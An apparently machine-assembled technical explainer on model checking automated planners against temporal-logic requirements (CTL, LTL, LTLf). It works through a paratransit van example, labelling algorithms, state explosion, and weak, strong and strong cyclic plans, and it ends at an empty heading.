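# Checking a planner's actions against requirements written in temporal logic

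## What does it mean to check a planner against a temporal requirement?

A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by reasoning about the states they lead to. Planners route buses, schedule factories and steer robots, and the people who depend on them usually have requirements about the order or timing of events, such as that a passenger arrives before a deadline or that nobody isolates a machine before an operator has approved it. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such requirements exactly. In model checking, a program takes a formula and a description of everything that can happen, and decides whether the formula holds. Checking a planner against a temporal requirement means running model checking on what the planner has chosen. The program reports whether the requirement holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a specific sequence of events that violates it.

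For example, a dispatcher might have one passenger, two vans and a rule that the passenger must be dropped off within 30 minutes. The near van takes 22 minutes with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it hits a jam and takes 41. The far van always takes 28. The near van's average is 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 41 = 23.9 minutes, so a planner that minimises expected travel time will pick it. That average is not enough to determine whether the choice satisfies the 30-minute rule.

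### Planners, plans and policies

A state describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the planner needs. An action is something the planner can do in a state. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) studies paratransit, a service that carries passengers on request instead of along fixed lines. Its states hold the route and location of every vehicle, the requests already assigned to each one, and the one outstanding request. An action assigns that request to a vehicle, so the planner has at most one action per vehicle in each state.

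They model the service as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent picks an action and the next state follows at random, with known probabilities. An MDP also has a numerical reward for each action in each state and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The two-van problem is an MDP with a single decision. Choosing the near van can lead to either of two states, while choosing the far van has only one possible outcome.

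Planners differ in what they output. A plan specifies the actions to take, either as a fixed sequence or as a program with branches. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, so one policy can produce many different sequences of actions depending on chance. Some planners also produce a search tree, which records the states and actions they explored before choosing. An and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows such a tree by simulating possible futures, mostly along the branches that look promising.

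A fixed plan can have several possible executions. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) gives the example of a robot told to pick up an object that may slip out of its hand. Whether such a plan counts as reaching its goal depends on how many of its executions are required to reach it. Planning researchers call a plan strong if all of its executions reach the goal and weak if at least one does. A weak plan isn't good enough for most practical purposes, but a strong plan may not exist, since the object could keep slipping.

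### What goes into a check and what comes out

Every check takes as input a model of what can happen, labels on the model's states, and a formula. The model consists of states and the transitions between them. The labels show which atomic propositions, or basic facts such as "dropped off", are true in each state. The states, transitions and labels together make up a Kripke structure. A path through it is a sequence of states in which each step follows a transition.

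In their Turing Award paper, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, add one condition, which is that every state must have at least one successor, so that paths can go on for ever. A van's trip obviously does not go on for ever. The usual remedy, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, adopt for programs that terminate, is to repeat the final state without end. Built this way, one structure for each choice, the two vans look like this:

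| Choice | State | Next state | Dropped off? | Time ≤ 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near van | n0: assigned, minute 0 | n1 or n2 | no | yes |
| Near van | n1: arrived, minute 22 | n1 | yes | yes |
| Near van | n2: arrived after the jam, minute 41 | n2 | yes | no |
| Far van | f0: assigned, minute 0 | f1 | no | yes |
| Far van | f1: arrived, minute 28 | f1 | yes | yes |

Two modelling decisions hide in this table. The clock stops at drop-off; if it kept running, the passenger would still count as dropped off at minute 31 and both vans would break the rule. And the probabilities have disappeared. The transition from n0 to n2 is there because a jam can happen, and it would be there just the same if jams came once in a million trips. (Other methods keep the probabilities and compute how likely a violation is.)

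The formula is the third input. Computation tree logic, or CTL, builds formulas from atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and two kinds of temporal symbol. The path quantifiers fix which futures count:

- A: on all paths from the current state.
- E: on at least one path from the current state.

The temporal operators fix when, along a path, something has to hold:

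- X p: p holds in the next state.
- F p: p holds now or in some later state.
- G p: p holds now and in every later state.
- p U q: q holds sooner or later, and p holds in every state before that.

In CTL a path quantifier must stand directly in front of every temporal operator, so the symbols come in pairs such as AG and EF. (An and colleagues use the names differently: A and E are "state quantifiers" in their paper, and F and G are the path quantifiers.)

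The dispatcher's rule becomes AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30), which means that in every state on every path, if the passenger is off the van, the clock reads 30 or less. The near van fails because one path leads to n2, which breaks the condition, although n0 (where nobody has arrived yet) and n1 satisfy it. The far van passes because f0 and f1, the only states it can reach, both satisfy the condition. Both vans satisfy EF(dropped off and time ≤ 30), which requires only that some path include an on-time drop-off. The near van can therefore arrive on time but isn't guaranteed to, and a dispatcher who confuses the two formulas could send the wrong van.

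When a checker answers "no", it normally also returns a counterexample, an execution that breaks the formula. For the near van, this is the path n0, n2, n2 and so on, which represents the jam. Clarke's part of the Turing paper describes these traces as invaluable for debugging and reports that some people use model checking only to get them. The early checker EMC did not produce counterexamples; Michael Browne added the feature to a successor in 1984. A single path can refute an AG formula but not an EF formula, because an EF formula fails only when no path reaches the desired state. When an E formula holds, the useful trace is a witness, an execution that shows it holds. For the near van and EF(dropped off and time ≤ 30), the witness is the run to n1.

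### Branching time and linear time

The main alternative to CTL is linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses X, F, G and U but has no path quantifiers. An LTL formula is true or false of a single path. A model satisfies the formula if it holds on every path, as though the formula began with an A. For the van rule, G(dropped off → time ≤ 30) in LTL and the AG version in CTL accept exactly the same models.

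Unlike LTL, CTL can require that an option stay open. Clarke and colleagues point out that the CTL formula AG EF start, meaning that the system can always be restarted, has no equivalent in LTL. An LTL formula is evaluated on each path separately, and a path doesn't record the alternatives the system could have taken, even though the restart may be on one of them. LTL also cannot express EF bad, meaning that some path reaches a bad state, because every LTL formula has an implicit A ("all paths") in front of it. One can instead check G(not bad) and reverse the verdict. This doesn't work for AG EF start, because its "some path" is nested inside an "all paths".

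This pattern is useful in planning. Suppose the robot's plan is to keep trying to pick up the object until it succeeds. AF held is false, because the object might slip every time. EF held is true, but it requires only that some execution succeeds. The plan is reasonable because success is still possible after any number of failures. Pistore and Vardi call a plan strong cyclic if every partial execution can be extended to one that reaches the goal. For a plan that stops when it reaches the goal, this amounts to AG EF goal. They also studied requirements between "some execution" and "all executions" by treating the choice of outcomes as a game in which a hostile player and a friendly one take turns. For goals of the form "reach a state where q holds", every such game is equivalent to weak, strong or strong cyclic planning. For LTL goals in general, there are eight distinct grades.

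LTL can also express things that CTL cannot. Suppose a van may sit at the depot with its engine off for as long as it likes, or make one trip and then park for good. On every path the engine is eventually off forever, which LTL writes as FG off. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG off, is false. On the path where the van never leaves the depot, the trip remains possible at every moment, so the van never reaches a state from which the engine stays off in all futures. No other CTL formula captures FG off either. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both CTL and LTL, but checking it takes more computation than checking CTL. The case for using CTL with planners is fairly practical. When outcomes are uncertain, what must happen can differ from what might happen, and CTL has a symbol for each.

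### Safety and liveness

Requirements also differ in what it takes to show that a run has broken them. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced both names, which Lamport took from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise for properties of infinite executions.

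- P is a safety property if every execution that breaks P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has some continuation that satisfies P.

A safety violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone, but a finite log can never prove that a liveness property has failed, because the required event could still happen. For example, "the passenger eventually gets off" is a liveness property, so a log showing the passenger still in the van after three hours does not refute it.

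The van rule is an invariant, the simplest kind of safety property. It has the form AG p, where p can be checked in each state alone, but only because the state includes the clock. An and colleagues' example formulas for dispatchers' questions are all invariants, covering pick-up time, drop-off time, seats and total travel time.

Invariants are easy to check, but they are also easy to satisfy for the wrong reason. A van that drives around forever with the passenger aboard never violates AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30), because the passenger is never dropped off. Ruling that out requires a second formula, the liveness property AF dropped off. Both vans in the example satisfy it, so checking the invariant alone causes no error there. Needing two formulas is typical, since Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example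 is "until". For p U q to hold, p must not become false before q becomes true, which is safety, and q must eventually become true, which is liveness.

### Origins

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic into computing by adapting a logic of tenses to programs that run side by side and, like operating systems, are not supposed to halt. Pnueli sorted the requirements on such programs into invariance and eventuality. He focused mostly on proving them by hand, but the paper's last section shows that an algorithm can decide eventualities for systems with finitely many states. Clarke and Emerson (1981), in *Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons Using Branching Time Temporal Logic*, then described a model checking algorithm for finite-state programs and had an experimental version running at Harvard. Queille and Sifakis independently arrived at essentially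 the same method. Planning researchers adopted the technique in the late 1990s. Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso (1997), in *Planning via Model Checking*, used it to build MBP, a planner for actions with uncertain effects, and Traverso and colleagues (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, defined weak, strong and strong cyclic plans in temporal logic.

### Checking a choice and building one

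Most of that planning work uses temporal logic to build plans. The algorithm takes a description of the domain and a formula, and either constructs a plan that satisfies the formula or reports that none exists. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) is a later example, with goals written as formulas about the past. Checking instead starts with a choice that a planner has already made. Clarke and Emerson's paper covered both construction and checking, with one algorithm that derives the synchronising part of a program from a formula and another that tests an existing program against a formula.

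Finding a plan that satisfies a temporal requirement is harder than checking one. If all executions have to satisfy an LTL goal, the worst-case time to find a plan grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, according to Pistore and Vardi. Checking an LTL formula on a given model takes time exponential in the formula's length, while checking a CTL formula takes time only linear in it. Even CTL checking can be slow, because the model can be enormous.

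Checking also works on a planner that was not given the formula. In the paratransit system, the dispatcher asks about a recommendation after the search has finished, and the question may involve a criterion that the planner was not optimising. However, a check does not repair a bad recommendation. It rejects the near van and shows the jam, but it gives no information about the far van, which needs its own check. This is easy with two vans, but with thousands of possible route plans, checking them one by one would be a poor way to find a good one, so the planner still has to do the search.

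## How does a model checker decide whether a formula holds?

Even a small structure can have infinitely many paths. The robot that keeps trying to pick up an object needs only two states, but it can succeed on the first attempt, on the thousandth or never, and each of these is a different path. A checker therefore can't go through the paths one by one. CTL checkers work on the states instead, since there are finitely many. Because every temporal operator in CTL has its own path quantifier, every formula is either true or false in a given state. The checker computes the set of states where the formula holds and then checks whether the initial state is in it.

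### Syntax and semantics

Formally, a Kripke structure is a triple M = (S, R, L), where S is the finite set of states, R the set of transitions and L(s) the set of atomic propositions true in state s. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, build CTL from a short grammar, in which p stands for any atomic proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | EX φ | EG φ | E[φ U φ]

The notation s ⊨ φ means that φ holds in state s. The states of a path from s are s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with s₀ = s.

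- s ⊨ p if p is in L(s).
- s ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold in s.
- s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both φ and ψ hold in s.
- s ⊨ EX φ if φ holds in some successor of s.
- s ⊨ EG φ if some path from s has φ true in every state.
- s ⊨ E[φ U ψ] if some path from s has a state sᵢ where ψ holds, with φ true in every state before sᵢ.

The other operators are abbreviations. EF φ is E[true U φ]. The A forms come from negating E forms: AX φ is ¬EX ¬φ, AG φ is ¬EF ¬φ, and AF φ is ¬EG ¬φ. A[φ U ψ] needs a longer formula, ¬E[¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)] ∧ ¬EG ¬ψ. The first part rules out paths where φ stops holding before ψ holds, and the second rules out paths where ψ never holds.

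### Labelling states

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gave the standard algorithm. It labels each state with the subformulas that hold there, starting with the shortest subformulas. For AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30), the algorithm reads the labels for "dropped off" and "time ≤ 30" from L, then works out the implication separately in each state. Only the last step, for AG, uses the transitions. By then the implication has its own label, so the algorithm can treat it like an atomic proposition. Nested operators therefore need no special handling.

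The temporal operators satisfy a set of equations. For example, EF p holds in a state if p holds in that state or EF p holds in some successor.

| Operator | Equation | Solution needed | Start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF p | EF p = p ∨ EX EF p | smallest | no states |
| AF p | AF p = p ∨ AX AF p | smallest | no states |
| E[p U q] | E[p U q] = q ∨ (p ∧ EX E[p U q]) | smallest | no states |
| EG p | EG p = p ∧ EX EG p | largest | all states |
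| AG p | AG p = p ∧ AX AG p | largest | all states |

Each equation defines a set of states in terms of itself, so a solution is a fixed point, meaning that putting the set into the right-hand side gives the same set back. An equation can have several solutions. Suppose a van is in a state c, with the passenger aboard, and the only successor of c is c itself. A set that contains c can satisfy the equation for AF dropped off, because all of c's successors are in the set. But this van never drops the passenger off, so the correct solution is the smallest one, which leaves c out. For AG, the correct solution is the largest. The smallest is useless because it is always the empty set.

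The checker finds both the smallest and the largest solution by iteration, as *Distributed CTL Model Checking in the Cloud* (2013) describes. For the smallest, it starts with the empty set and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly until the set stops changing. For the largest, it does the same but starts with the set of all states. The set can only grow in the first case and only shrink in the second, so the process stops after at most as many changes as there are states.

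### The near van by hand

The near van's structure is more instructive if we add a separate state for the jam, nj, in which the van is stuck in traffic at minute 15 with the passenger aboard. From n0 the van now goes either to n1 (arrived at minute 22) or to nj. From nj it goes to n2 (arrived at minute 41). The two arrival states each repeat forever, as before.

To check AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30), start with all four states and apply the equation.

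1. Remove n2, where the passenger is off the van and the clock reads 41. The other three states satisfy the implication.
2. Remove nj, because its successor n2 has gone.
3. Remove n0, because one of its successors, nj, has gone. The other successor, n1, is still there, but AX requires all of them.
4. Nothing more changes. Only n1 is left.

The start state n0 is not in the final set, so the formula fails. The order of removal also gives the counterexample. The checker removed n0 because its successor nj had been removed, and nj because its successor n2 had been removed. Following these successors from n0 gives the path n0, nj, n2, n2, and so on, which reaches the violation two steps from the start.

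For AF dropped off, the checker works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set and adding states. It first adds n1 and n2, where the passenger is off. It then adds nj, whose only successor is now in the set, and finally n0, so the formula holds. If the jam could last indefinitely, nj would have a transition to itself. The checker could then never add nj, because one of its successors, nj itself, would not already be in the set. The counterexample would be the path n0, nj, nj, nj, and so on forever. No finite part of this path refutes AF, so a checker reports the loop.

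For nested formulas, the checker repeats the procedure, working from the inside out. To check AG EF held for the robot, it first computes EF held, starting with the state where the robot has the object and then adding the state where the robot is still trying. Both states now have the label, so the largest-solution step for AG removes nothing and the formula holds. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) writes the computation for AG EF p as one expression, νX.((μY. p ∨ EX Y) ∧ AX X), where μ marks a smallest solution and ν a largest one.

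### What a check costs

Clarke and colleagues avoid repeatedly applying an equation to the whole structure, which may take one round per state on a long chain. For E[p U q], they start from the q-states and follow transitions backwards through p-states, labelling as they go. For A[p U q], they use a depth-first search that explores each state at most once. If the search returns to a state it is still exploring, it has found a cycle on which p holds but q never does, so the formula is false there.

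The total time is proportional to the length of the formula times the combined number of states and transitions. The near van has four states and five transitions, and its formula has four symbols (AG, →, and two propositions), so the bound is 4 × 9 = 36 elementary steps, up to a constant factor.

Their paper also includes a test that resembles the problem of the slippery object. They checked the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender keeps resending a message over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives. The structure had 251 states. Three formulas, which together required sending and receiving to alternate correctly, were all false because the channel might lose every copy of a message. They then restricted the path quantifiers to fair paths, on which chosen conditions hold infinitely often, and all three formulas became true. CTL can't express this restriction inside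 a formula, so the checker takes the conditions as a separate input, and its running time grows in proportion to their number. A user could make AF held true for the robot in the same way, by excluding the path on which the object slips every time, but this would be an assumption about the gripper that the check doesn't verify.

LTL checkers usually translate the negated formula into an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the paths on which the original formula fails. They then combine the automaton with the model and search for a path in the model that the automaton accepts. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so checking takes time proportional to the size of the model but, in the worst case, exponential in the length of the formula. CTL* has the same exponential bound.

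Katoen (2019), in *Branching Time Versus Linear Time*, argues that CTL checking is not more efficient than LTL checking for a property that both logics can express, because the LTL formula can be exponentially shorter. In his example, an LTL formula of modest length states that no route visits each of n points exactly once. The obvious CTL formula lists every possible order of the points, which is more than 3.6 million orders when n is 10, and no CTL formula of polynomial length can express the property unless P = NP. Vardi goes further and calls CTL's computational advantage over LTL "perhaps illusory". For a short deadline rule, the difference hardly matters in either direction, because even an exponential factor is small when the formula is short.

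### When the model is too large

The size of the model matters much more. It grows exponentially with the number of components that can change independently, a problem known as state explosion. Ten vehicles, each in one of 100 positions, have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations of positions. Even an algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of that model is impractical, since storing one bit per state would take 12.5 million terabytes. In 1986 Clarke and colleagues recommended their method for systems of up to a few thousand states.

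Symbolic model checking describes sets of states with Boolean formulas instead of listing the states. Burch and colleagues encode each state as a string of bits, and a set's formula is true for exactly the strings in that set. They store the formula as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one bit and each route ends at 0 or 1. In a model with 60 bits, the set of states whose first bit is 1 has 2⁵⁹ members (more than 10¹⁷), but its diagram tests only that bit. The checker applies the fixed-point equations to these diagrams instead of to lists. It can quickly tell when the set has stopped changing and the iteration is finished, because each set has exactly one diagram for a given order of the bits.

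Burch and colleagues reported in 1992 that they had verified models with more than 10²⁰ states, while the explicit methods in the literature reached only about 10⁸. One of their examples was a pipelined circuit, whose regular structure suits the method. They acknowledged that diagrams don't prevent the explosion in every case. The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits, and a model without much regularity may have no good order. A planner's model of traffic could easily lack that regularity.

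A checker can also shrink the model by merging bisimilar states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every move from either one can be matched by a move from the other to a bisimilar state. Katoen states the theorem that, in finite structures, bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same CTL formulas, so keeping one state from each group doesn't change any result. If the ten vehicles are interchangeable and no label names a particular one, the checker can merge states that differ only by a swap of vehicles. This reduces the number of states by a factor of at most 10!, which still leaves more than 10¹³.

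Bounded model checking gives up on exploring everything. It fixes a number of steps k and writes one large Boolean formula, which is true exactly when the variables s₀ to sₖ describe a run that breaks the requirement:

start(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample. The idea came from planning, where researchers had already used such solvers to find plans of a given length. A plan that reaches a goal is a counterexample to the claim that the goal is never reached.

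If the solver finds nothing, there is no violation within k steps, and nothing follows about step k + 1. On the near van, a check with k = 1 finds no problem, because the late drop-off is two steps away. With k = 2 the solver returns the jam. The user can raise k until it covers the longest of the shortest routes from the start to any reachable state, and then the check of an invariant is complete. For a large model that number may be unknown or far out of reach. But if every execution of a plan finishes within 20 steps, k = 20 settles any invariant. Liveness properties need a different search, for a run that loops back on itself without the required event. (Some checkers of incomplete models return "unknown" as a third answer, which is more honest than "true" when the bound has cut off part of the model.)

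### What each logic leaves out

The robot example proves that AG EF p has no LTL equivalent. A structure satisfies an LTL formula when the formula holds on every path, so deleting paths can't make the formula false. The robot's structure satisfies AG EF held. Deleting the transition on which the grip succeeds leaves only one of the original paths from the start, the one where the object slips forever. Any LTL formula that was true of the original structure is still true, but AG EF held is now false, so no LTL formula can be equivalent to it.

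De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), point out a limit of linear-time logic in planning. It can express the rule that an action happens only when its precondition holds, but not that the action is *possible* whenever the precondition holds, because it describes runs that happen and not runs that could have happened. The second rule is easy to write in CTL, for instance as AG(at stop → EX boarding).

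Proving that FG p has no CTL equivalent takes more work. A theorem in Katoen's lecture narrows down the candidates. If a CTL formula has any LTL equivalent, deleting its path quantifiers produces one. A natural next step is to try the four ways of adding path quantifiers to FG off, where "off" again means that a van's engine is off.

- AF AG off is too strong, as the van that may wait at the depot forever or make one last trip has already shown.
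- AF EG off is too weak. Take a van that can leave the depot and return as often as it likes. It could always stay at the depot from now on, so the formula holds at once, but on the path where it keeps making trips the engine never stays off.
- EF AG off and EF EG off are also too weak, since one suitable path is enough to satisfy them.

This leaves open whether a more complicated CTL formula could express FG p. The full proof rules that out by constructing, for every length n, a pair of structures that no CTL formula of length n or less can distinguish, although FG p holds in only one of them.

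### Plans that end

All of these definitions use infinite paths, but most plans stop. The usual fix in planning is to repeat the last state forever, as in the van tables, but stopping then looks the same as carrying on without change. Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2009), in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection*, show that, with the added loop, CTL without X can't distinguish a system that has halted because no move is available from one that loops forever in the same condition. In planning, these would be a van with no legal action left and a van that keeps choosing to wait. They propose adding a new state, labelled to mark the halt, with a transition to it from every state where the system is stuck.

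The alternative is to change the logic so that its formulas can be evaluated on finite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi define LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, where a trace is a finite sequence of states. G p now means that p holds from the current state to the last one. X p means that there is a next state and p holds in it, so X p is false in the last state whatever p is. A weak version of "next", ¬X¬p, is true in the last state and has the same truth value as X p in every other state.

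A third convention appends an "end" marker that repeats forever and makes every other proposition false. The far van's run, f0 followed by f1, shows how much depends on the choice:

| Formula | Last state repeats | LTLf | End marker repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(dropped off → time ≤ 30) | true | true | true |
| G(time ≤ 30) | true | true | false |
| G(dropped off → X dropped off) | true | false | false |

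The deadline rule is safe under all three. G(time ≤ 30) fails with an end marker because the proposition "time ≤ 30" becomes false once the run is over. The last formula is meant to require that a passenger who gets off stays off. Under LTLf, it fails on every run that ends with a successful drop-off, because X requires a next state and the final state has none. It holds if weak next replaces X.

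Some formulas that differ on infinite runs become equivalent on finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi note that GF p, "p keeps happening", and FG p, "eventually p holds for good", both reduce to p holding in the last state. Some requirements also become impossible to satisfy. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014), give conditions that amount to a patrol: the robot visits room a at least once, every visit to a is followed by a visit to b, every visit to b is followed by a visit to a, and the robot is never in both rooms at once. An infinite run can satisfy these conditions, but no finite run can, because nothing follows the final visit.

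De Giacomo and colleagues also found that researchers had often treated the finite reading and the end-marker reading as interchangeable, although the two can disagree. Testing whether they agree on a particular formula is an LTL problem, so an ordinary model checker can do it. The researchers tested 18 standard patterns for describing business processes, such as "every a is followed by a b", and 17 had the same truth value under both readings. The exception was a pattern meant to stop task b from coming immediately after task a. On a finite run, its formula also prevents a from being the last task, a restriction that had been left out of published descriptions of the pattern.

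## How is a planner's output turned into a model?

A planner returns a list of actions, a program with branches or a policy. To turn this output into a Kripke structure, the user combines it with the domain, which describes every available action and its possible outcomes. Anything the output doesn't determine becomes a branch in the structure.

### A fixed sequence of actions

Planners for problems without uncertainty usually read the domain in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard language of the field's competitions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. This plan takes a passenger to a clinic:

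| Action | Precondition | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to stop | van at depot | van at stop | van at depot |
| Board | van at stop, passenger at stop | passenger aboard | passenger at stop |
| Drive to clinic | van at stop | van at clinic | van at stop |
| Alight | van at clinic, passenger aboard | passenger at clinic | passenger aboard |

At the start, the van is at the depot and the passenger is at the stop. Applying the four actions in order gives a path of five states, each labelled with the facts true in it. Facts that an action doesn't change carry over to the next state. There is only one path, so the path quantifiers A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path") are equivalent. If the plan left out the first action, a precondition of "board" would be false and the path would end at the initial state.

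Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a program that checks PDDL plans. It accepts a plan if every action can be executed and the goal holds in the final state, and it suggests repairs for flawed plans. The organisers of the third International Planning Competition used it on several thousand plans.

VAL also handles actions that take time. It splits each one into a start and an end, and tests any condition that has to hold throughout the interval between them. This is harder when a quantity such as battery charge changes continuously. One example in the paper is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at t = 0.5 it is about −0.44. A model with only a start state and an end state would miss the violation, so VAL has to find where the expression equals zero.

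Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced constraints on the whole run, such as "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "within". Each is judged on the one finite run that a plan produces. "Within 30, dropped off" is true if the passenger is off the van in some state at minute 30 or earlier. Unlike AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30), it requires a drop-off. The user can also mark a constraint as a preference, which a plan may violate at a penalty. PDDL3 constraints can mention only states, but Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2023) introduced a version for actions in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*.

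General-purpose model checkers don't read PDDL. Li, Dong and colleagues automated the translation for part of PDDL. According to their paper, *Model Checking Approach to Automated Planning*, earlier researchers translated planning problems by hand, which caused errors and often lost information, such as which objects an action may apply to. Validators can have errors too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that speed optimisations in the validator VAL make it hard to see whether its code follows PDDL's intended meaning, and they offer a formally verified validator.

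### Plans with branches, and policies

A plan with branches can do different things in the same state. Pistore and Vardi give an example with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The plan puts B on A, puts C on B, takes C off, takes B off and waits. The arrangement with B on A and C on the table occurs twice. The plan puts C on B the first time and puts B back on the table the second time.

A model that recorded only the arrangement of the blocks would merge these two moments into one state. It would then contain a run in which C goes up and comes down forever, so AF AG(all blocks on the table) would be false. The real plan satisfies that formula because, even if a tower collapses on the way, the plan then waits with all the blocks on the table.

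The model has to include the plan's memory. *Plan Validation for Extended Goals under Partial Observability (preliminary report)* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2002) treats a plan as a machine with a finite number of internal contexts, which are much like a program's current line and stored values. At each step, the current context and a new observation determine the plan's next action and next context. A state of the model is a triple of domain state, observation and context, and its labels come from the domain state. The model need not fix the initial state, the outcome of each action or the sensor readings. The plan must specify an executable action in every triple it can reach, because otherwise some paths would stop partway.

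The planner MBP includes a validator of this kind. As Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *MBP*, explain, it combines the plan's machine with the domain's and runs a model checker on the result, whether MBP or a person wrote the plan. (A plan written as ordinary program code first has to be translated into such a machine.)

A policy needs no context, because its action depends only on the current state. The model consists of the states the policy can reach and, in each state, the transitions of the action it chooses. Pereira and de Barros, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Extended Reachability Goals*, call this the policy's execution structure. Only the outcome of each action, which depends on the environment, is left undetermined. If the transitions keep their probabilities, the model is a Markov chain.

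A policy may not specify an action for some states it can reach. In Pereira and de Barros's definition, the agent then does nothing forever, so the state repeats. If a real robot would call for help instead, a check on this model could wrongly reject a liveness property. A search tree can also serve as a model, but it contains only the futures the planner explored.

### The planner's choices and the environment's outcomes

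The path quantifier A covers every path in the model, whether a branch comes from the planner's choice or from traffic. In the two-van example, the whole domain can start from one state d, where the request is still open at minute 0. The action "near" leads to n1 (arrived at minute 22) or n2 (arrived at minute 41), and "far" leads to f1 (arrived at minute 28). In the Kripke structure, d has three outgoing transitions, with no record of which action each belongs to.

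| Formula at d | Whole domain | Near van chosen | Far van chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30) | false | false | true |
| EF(dropped off and time ≤ 25) | true | true | false |

Suppose the dispatcher has picked the far van and checks the first formula on the whole domain. The checker returns "false" with the path d, n2, n2 and so on, in which the van the dispatcher didn't pick is stuck in traffic. The second formula is true on the whole domain because of the near van, even though the far van can't arrive by minute 25. To judge a choice, the user has to delete the transitions of the rejected actions before running the check.

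Some results on the whole domain also apply to individual plans. If AG p holds in the domain, it holds for every plan, and if EF p fails there, no plan can reach p.

Checking the whole domain can also find a plan when each action has only one possible outcome. Li and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which four injured soldiers must cross a bridge at night within 60 minutes. They have one torch, the bridge carries two people at a time, and the soldiers need 5, 10, 20 and 25 minutes to cross. The claim to check is that they never all get across in time, so any counterexample is a plan. In one counterexample, the 5- and 10-minute soldiers cross, the 5-minute soldier returns, the 20- and 25-minute soldiers cross, the 10-minute soldier returns, and the 5- and 10-minute soldiers cross again, which takes 10 + 5 + 25 + 10 + 10 = 60 minutes.

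This method can return a bad plan when outcomes are uncertain. If the dispatcher asks for a proof that no passenger ever arrives within 30 minutes, the counterexample may be the path d, n1, n1 and so on, where the near van meets no traffic jam. This path fixes the traffic as well as the action, so it proves only that the near van can be on time.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Once the model contains only the planner's choices, short CTL formulas can express the standard requirements that a plan be weak, strong or strong cyclic. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) gives algorithms for building all three kinds of plan.

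| Class | Formula on the plan's model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF goal | Send the near van; the goal is an arrival within 30 minutes |
| Strong | AF goal | Send the far van; same goal |
| Strong cyclic | AG EF goal | Phone a driver until the driver answers; the goal is an answer |

The near van's plan is weak but not strong cyclic, because after the jam the van can no longer arrive within 30 minutes. The phoning plan and the robot's repeated attempts to pick up a slippery object are both strong cyclic but not strong.

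D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina describe strong cyclic plans as arguably the default solution for domains where outcomes are uncertain but the agent can observe them. Accepting such a plan still means assuming that each attempt can succeed. For example, a plan in which a dispatcher calls a driver until the driver answers will pass the check even if the driver's phone is switched off and the calling would never end.

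AG EF goal fits only plans that stop when they reach the goal. Suppose a van takes a passenger to the clinic and then drives home for the night. The goal is "van at clinic", and once the van is home, no later state satisfies it, so AG EF goal is false even though the plan got the passenger to the clinic. Bertoli and colleagues' 2002 paper uses A(EF goal W goal) instead. W is the "weak until" operator, and p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. The van's plan satisfies this formula because the clinic has to remain reachable only until the van gets there.

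Many requirements involve more than reaching a state once. For example, an air conditioner should bring a room into a temperature range and keep it there, which is written `AF AG (in range)`. If a pump may fail to start, that may be impossible, and the user might accept the weaker `EF AG (in range)`. In *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-deterministic Domains*, Pistore and Traverso (2001) gave an algorithm that takes such CTL formulas as goals. They proved that every plan it returns satisfies the goal and that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

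The algorithm in *Symbolic techniques for planning with extended goals in non-deterministic domains* (Pistore, Bettin and Traverso, 2001) turns the goal into an automaton that guides the search. The resulting plans may need memory, since the right action can depend on which parts of the goal the plan has already achieved. In tests in MBP, the algorithm added fairly little computing time compared with algorithms that can only reach a goal state.

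### When the plan can't see the whole state

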